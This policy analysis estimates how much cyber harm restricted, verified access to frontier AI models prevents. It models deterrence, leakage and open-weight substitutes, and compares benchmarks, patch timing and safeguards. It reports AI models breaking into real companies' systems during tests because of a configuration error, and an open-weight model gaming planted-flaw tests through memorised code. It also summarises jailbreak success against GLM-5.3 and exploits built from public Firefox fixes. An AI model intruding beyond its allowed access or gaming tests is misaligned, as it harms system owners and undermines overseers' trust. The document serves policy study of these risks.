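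Optimistically, the empty row in the table suggests that verified access works. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Mythos models, which it gives only to approved users. Some groups did try to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes. Vetting may have kept out people who would have misused the models, and fear of exposure may have restrained some of those who got in.

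But the row would probably be empty or nearly empty even if neither effect existed. The verified programmes are new and have few users compared with ordinary chatbots, so few cases are likely so far. Misuse by a professional is also harder to spot. And a developer that found a case might close the account quietly to avoid embarrassing its vetting team.

Two of the 17 cases suggest how an attacker might eventually pass verification. The alleged ringleader in Seoul had spent three years in a paid job imitating attackers. He left that job in 2022, so he might have struggled to meet Anthropic's requirement that unaccredited testing firms provide evidence of recent work. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies that the same person had broken into and extorted. Anthropic accepts public credit for a recently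 discovered flaw as evidence that a testing firm is genuine. Such credit shows that someone has found and reported a flaw, but not what they did with any others they found.

### Attacks without an attacker

Some break-ins in 2026 had no malicious user. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had given the models internet access. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN and The Indian Express reported. Threatening to punish users can't prevent such incidents, because no user decided to attack anyone. A court or regulator could still penalise the developer,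 which is much easier to find than most of the people in the table.

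## How much harm restricted access could prevent

Nobody can count the attacks that a restriction prevents, because they leave no police reports or company blog posts. A rough estimate can at least show which facts matter most.

### A simple estimate

The 100% baseline is all the harm that people would cause with cyber uplift from the strongest AI models if anyone could use them anonymously. This is much less than the harm from all cybercrime. If uplift accounted for a fifth of cybercrime damage, preventing 40% of the uplift's harm would reduce the total damage by 8%.

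Verified access would leave this share of the harm:

r(1 − d) + (1 − r)[l + (1 − l)s]

- r is the share of the harm that legally reachable users would cause.
- d is the part of their harm that the restriction deters.
- l is the part of the excluded users' harm that goes ahead because the restricted model leaks to them.
- s is the part of the uplift that a substitute gives.

Excluded users who gain access through leakage do as much harm as they would under open access. The rest use a substitute, and the formula assumes that their harm falls in proportion to the uplift they lose.

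For illustration, let reachable users cause 30% of the harm, d be 0.5, l be 0.1 and s be 0.6. Reachable users then still cause 0.3 × 0.5, or 15% of the original harm. Excluded users cause 0.7 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6), or about 45%. The restriction therefore prevents about 40%. A better or worse substitute changes the result a lot:

| Substitute's share of the uplift (s) | Prevented by deterrence | Prevented by exclusion | Total | Total if deterred users switch to the substitute |
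|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 15% | 50% | 65% | 62% |
| 0.6 | 15% | 25% | 40% | 31% |
| 0.9 | 15% | 6% | 21% | 8% |

Most of the benefit comes from exclusion when substitutes are poor, and from deterrence when they are nearly as good as the restricted model. The benefit from deterrence is fragile because a user who is afraid of leaving records with Anthropic can switch to an open-weight model. The last column assumes that every deterred user does so.

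Some attackers wouldn't switch to a substitute, because running a large model takes money and some skill. Those who do switch can still be caught through other evidence. With a substitute at 0.9, the true figure would be between 8% and 21%.

The value of 0.5 for d is probably too high, because d covers only what verified access adds to the deterrence of ordinary law. In the earlier example, a developer's records raised the chance of punishment in a cooperating country from 14.4% to about 21%. If that increase made d 0.1, the restriction would prevent 28% of the harm rather than 40%, with s at 0.6. With d kept at 0.5, tripling leakage to 0.3 would lower the total to about 35%. The quality of the substitutes deserves the most attention, because raising s to 0.9 would lower the total to 21%.

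### How many tasks open-weight models complete

The strongest open-weight model with detailed cyber results is GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai announced in August 2026. Its results, which news.baeke.info (2026) reports, can be compared with those of Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 and of GLM-5.2, the model Z.ai had released in June:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 | GLM-5.3 relative to Mythos 5 |
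|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding known flaws | not available | 84.5% | 83.8% | 101% |
| ExploitBench: building a complete exploit for a given flaw | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 70% |
| ExploitGym: tasks completed in two hours | 29 | 105 | 181 | 58% |

If harm followed these scores exactly, s would be about 1 for finding flaws and 0.6 to 0.7 for exploiting them. Two months earlier, s for exploitation would have been between 0.15 and 0.3. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes all the gains to further training of the base model behind GLM-5.2, and reports that cyber ability developed faster than the company expected. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that the ability to develop exploits had more than doubled, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026).

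Open-weight models do worse on long attacks. The security company Irregular gave GLM-5.3 13 scenarios in which it had to plan an attack and carry it through several dependent stages. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none of the scenarios but never finished ten of them. It completed the other three at least once, which was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model.

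Scores for finding flaws may also overstate how well models find unknown ones. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and found that GLM-5.3 had often memorised the original code during training, which contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model can find a planted flaw by comparing the code with the memorised version, but an attacker looking for a zero-day has no clean version to compare. Irregular saw the same behaviour in closed models, so it affects each model's score more than the gap between open and closed models.

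The low price of open-weight models could reduce how much harm restricted access prevents. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated attack on a company network. In its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, one long run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese models. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help if the model succeeds occasionally, but not if it always gets stuck at the same step.

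### How many months they are behind

The same tests can be used to measure how long after a closed model's release an open-weight model matches it. In July 2026, AISI estimated this gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. In the 32-step network attack, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled, and got only as far as a model released almost seven months before GLM-5.2.

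*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, also found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* assesses the newer GLM-5.3 using an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines several tests. The longer lag doesn't necessarily mean the gap has widened, because Epoch and AISI use different tests.

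*How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 general benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months behind on private ones. If cyber tests follow the same pattern, the public scores in the table make the substitutes look better than they are.

The lag in months still has to be converted into a value for s. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* offers one way to do this. It measures how long a human expert would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. For models released since 2024, that length has doubled every 5.7 months. GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model, was 5.7 months behind the best closed models, so it could manage tasks about half as long. But a tool limited to tasks half as long may do much less than half the harm if the attack depends on one long step, or nearly all of the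 harm if a person can do that step instead.

The restricted models have meanwhile improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports results on AISI's hardest simulated network, which has stronger defences and no deliberately planted route in. With their cyber safeguards switched off, both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GLM-5.3 would probably fail too, since it scores well below GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench. For attacks this hard, s may therefore be close to zero.

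So s rises as open-weight models catch up with a particular restricted model, and drops when developers release a stronger one. Suppose it is 0.2 for the first six months after a model's release and 0.9 for the next 18. With the other inputs unchanged and no switching, restricting that model would prevent about 32% of the harm over the two years, but half of that benefit would come in the first six months. GLM-5.3's position may already be out of date, since Moonshot AI planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and early results suggested it might be stronger.

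### What skilled attackers gain

An expert can make up for a weaker model by splitting a task into pieces, correcting the model's mistakes and giving it better tools. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) pointed out that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without Mythos. The security company Aisle claimed its AI agents had outperformed Mythos in several tests. *‘Dangerous’ AI Models Are Coming No Matter What* quotes Bruce Schneier as saying that smaller, cheaper open models can match Mythos with more sophisticated prompting.

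This suggests that s is higher for a state hacking team than for a beginner who needs the model to do everything. If so, restricting access least affects the most capable excluded users. The alleged ringleader in Seoul, a former professional tester, relied partly on an open-source program.

But even experts may gain from the newest models. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on individual tasks in finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concluded that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, though not in fully hardened ones. Astra was barely better than Sol at evasion, scoring 52% compared with 51%.

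All these tests compare one model with another. To measure s for skilled attackers, researchers would have to give some experts a restricted model and others the best open tools, then compare how many realistic targets each group broke into. Without such a trial, any value for s, including those in the table, is an educated guess based on test scores.

The other inputs have even less behind them:

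| Input | Illustrative value | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harm from reachable users (r) | 0.3 | A guess. Known cases are too few, and investigators often can't tell where the attacker lives |
| Part deterred (d) | 0.5 | A guess. Studies of police and DNA databases suggest some effect, but none covers AI users |
| Leakage (l) | 0.1 | A guess. Stolen access is common, but nobody knows how much harm it causes |
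| Substitute's share of the uplift (s) | 0.2 to 0.9 | Partly measured, through model tests rather than real attacks |

### Using the delay

If attackers get the same capability six months later and the same flaws are still unfixed, the restriction has mostly postponed the harm. A hospital that would have lost its files in April loses them in October instead. The delay has some value to its patients, but a lasting benefit depends on fixing the flaws in the meantime.

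The speed of repair therefore matters as much as the length of the delay. Suppose that each month, half of the computers still vulnerable to a flaw receive the fix. After six months, fewer than 2% remain vulnerable. If fixing half of them takes two years instead, 84% are still vulnerable after six months. Browsers that update themselves may be closer to the faster case, while equipment in a hospital or a water plant may be closer to the slower one.

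Defenders also need access to the model during the delay. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) credits the limited release of Mythos Preview in April with giving defenders a head start, during which they found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. It adds that models with similar abilities "have now arrived". Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights in late August, less than five months after the April announcement. A freelancer who first got access to a Mythos model in October therefore had no head start over an attacker using GLM-5.3.

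Z.ai tried a much shorter delay, holding back the weights for two weeks and giving selected security partners access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Chinese security teams working with the model found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects. Two weeks might be enough to fix a few urgent flaws, but volunteers who maintain open-source software could hardly deal with thousands.

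Not every flaw that is found gets fixed, and publishing a fix creates a new danger because attackers can compare the old code with the new, work out what was wrong, and attack people who haven't updated. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested this on Firefox, whose developers publish fixes in its source code before users receive them. They gave GLM-5.3 only information that was public when each version came out, and up to 48 hours to build an attack.

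It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. A user only had to visit a web page for the attacker to copy files from their computer. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and Mozilla fixed it in the 27 October release.

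The $1,000 figure excludes more than $100,000 that Ament and colleagues spent on experiments and on building a realistic test environment. They spent about as much again on similar attacks on Chrome, which failed. Even so, an attacker who needs less than two days can strike before a fix reaches users, even though Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, which is faster than most software. The researchers recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and not publishing several fixes together if an attacker could combine the flaws.

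The 10,000 discoveries could therefore help attackers as well as defenders if the fixes reach users slowly. In April, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) forecast more attacks on known but unpatched flaws. In late October, so many critical flaws were disclosed, including in the code-hosting platform GitLab, that people began calling it "Black October". The Wall Street Journal reported that the specialists who respond to attacks were under strain. More disclosures can mean that defenders are finding flaws sooner, so they don't by themselves show that attackers are winning.

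Defenders also don't necessarily adopt new tools as fast as attackers do. IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* notes that attackers face fewer regulatory and operational constraints, while hospitals, utilities and government agencies often lack money and expertise. A bank, for example, has to test an update before installing it on the computers that handle payments, while a thief can try an exploit the day he gets it. The think tank wants governments to pay for training and technical help, which would let defenders do more with any delay in attackers' access.

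### Safeguards for everyone, or no release

A developer could instead give everybody the same model and rely on refusals, classifiers and monitoring to stop misuse. It could also keep the model to itself. To compare these options on equal terms, assume that anyone who can't get the help they want uses a substitute:

| Policy | Harm prevented if s = 0.2 | If s = 0.6 | If s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
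| Verified access | 62% | 31% | 8% |
| Safeguards for everyone, with 10% of the uplift getting through | 72% | 36% | 9% |
| Safeguards for everyone, with 50% getting through | 40% | 20% | 5% |
| No release | 80% | 40% | 10% |

Withholding a model comes out best only because the table leaves out the benefits to defenders. Without Mythos Preview, its approved users would have had to find those 10,000 flaws some other way or not at all. Once good substitutes exist, withholding a model also prevents little more harm than verified access does. With a substitute at 0.9, the difference is two percentage points.

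Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for "Critical" capability. A model reaches that threshold if it can develop working zero-day exploits for many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction. OpenAI chose to restrict Astra's release rather than withhold the model entirely.

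Safeguards that apply to everyone can prevent more harm than verified access if they work well enough, because they also restrain the half of reachable users whom the threat of punishment doesn't deter. It is hard to say whether they do. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to bypass safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, the attempts aren't independent, a single answer is not a whole attack, and OpenAI may close the account first. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, which it can do without verifying anyone's identity.

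Safeguards strong enough to stop an attacker also stop a tester who asks for the same exploit, which is why both companies add verified access. This combination works only as well as the safeguards on the public models. A stranger who gets past them gains leaked access, as does someone with a stolen key, so weak safeguards raise l for the whole excluded population.

Open-weight models can't offer the same protection. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against the safeguarded Claude models they tested. Claude's developer, Anthropic, competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, but Ament and colleagues also met no refusals when they called their Firefox attacks a security exercise. Even good safeguards would not last, because anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

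Z.ai has a reasonable case for publishing its model weights. According to Baptista and Chen, the company argues that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools too, rather than depending on a few companies that decide who is trustworthy. An open-weight model would have served the freelancers and the hospitals in barred regions that verified access leaves out. IAPS suggests open access for low-risk abilities, managed access for medium-risk ones, and denial by default for those on the level of a nation-state. But a developer can't take back published weights if it has misjudged the risk.

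### If dangerous models will spread anyway

Many security experts think it is a mistake to focus on access to any one model. Tarah Wheeler, who runs security at the consultancy TPO Group, called it "myopic in the extreme" to think that Anthropic's competitors would not develop similar abilities. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, drew a similar conclusion from a June warning by the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. He thought the agencies no longer believed that anyone could limit these abilities to well-meaning users, and wanted organisations to prepare.

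They were right that these abilities would spread, and it happened faster than some insiders expected. In April, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, spoke of preparing for Mythos-like abilities to be widely available "in 6, 12, 24 months". GLM-5.3 reached that level in less than five months, at least for building exploits.

Even a temporary restriction can be useful. Schneier expected other models to match Mythos within months, and open models slightly later, which would give defenders that long to prepare. AISI also describes the lag as preparation time, but warns that it is short. The two sides mostly agree that the models will spread, but disagree about whether defenders can do enough in half a year to justify denying some of them access.

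People also disagree about how much harm the delay prevented. A few weeks after GLM-5.3's weights came out, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had been open from April. He expected more attacks, but as an acceleration rather than a sudden change. Lambert (2026) reconsidered this view after Black October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. He largely stood by it but was nervous about it, and thought "fine" understated the expense and disruption ahead. He also pointed out that a working Firefox exploit harms nobody until the attacker gets people to visit a page that contains it. If such later steps are what limits attackers, better models add less harm than their test scores suggest, and restricting them prevents less harm.

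Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the security company Veracode, asks whether a particular restriction reduces the risk or "mainly slows down the people trying to make systems safer". The answer can change within one model's lifetime. In June, restricting Mythos 5 could have kept substantial help from excluded attackers, because it completed 181 ExploitGym tasks and the best open-weight model completed only 29. By September, the best open-weight model completed 105, while the burden on a freelancer without access to Mythos 5 was the same. Developers could relax the limits on an older model once open-weight models match it, and keep strict checks for models such as Astra that still have no close substitute.
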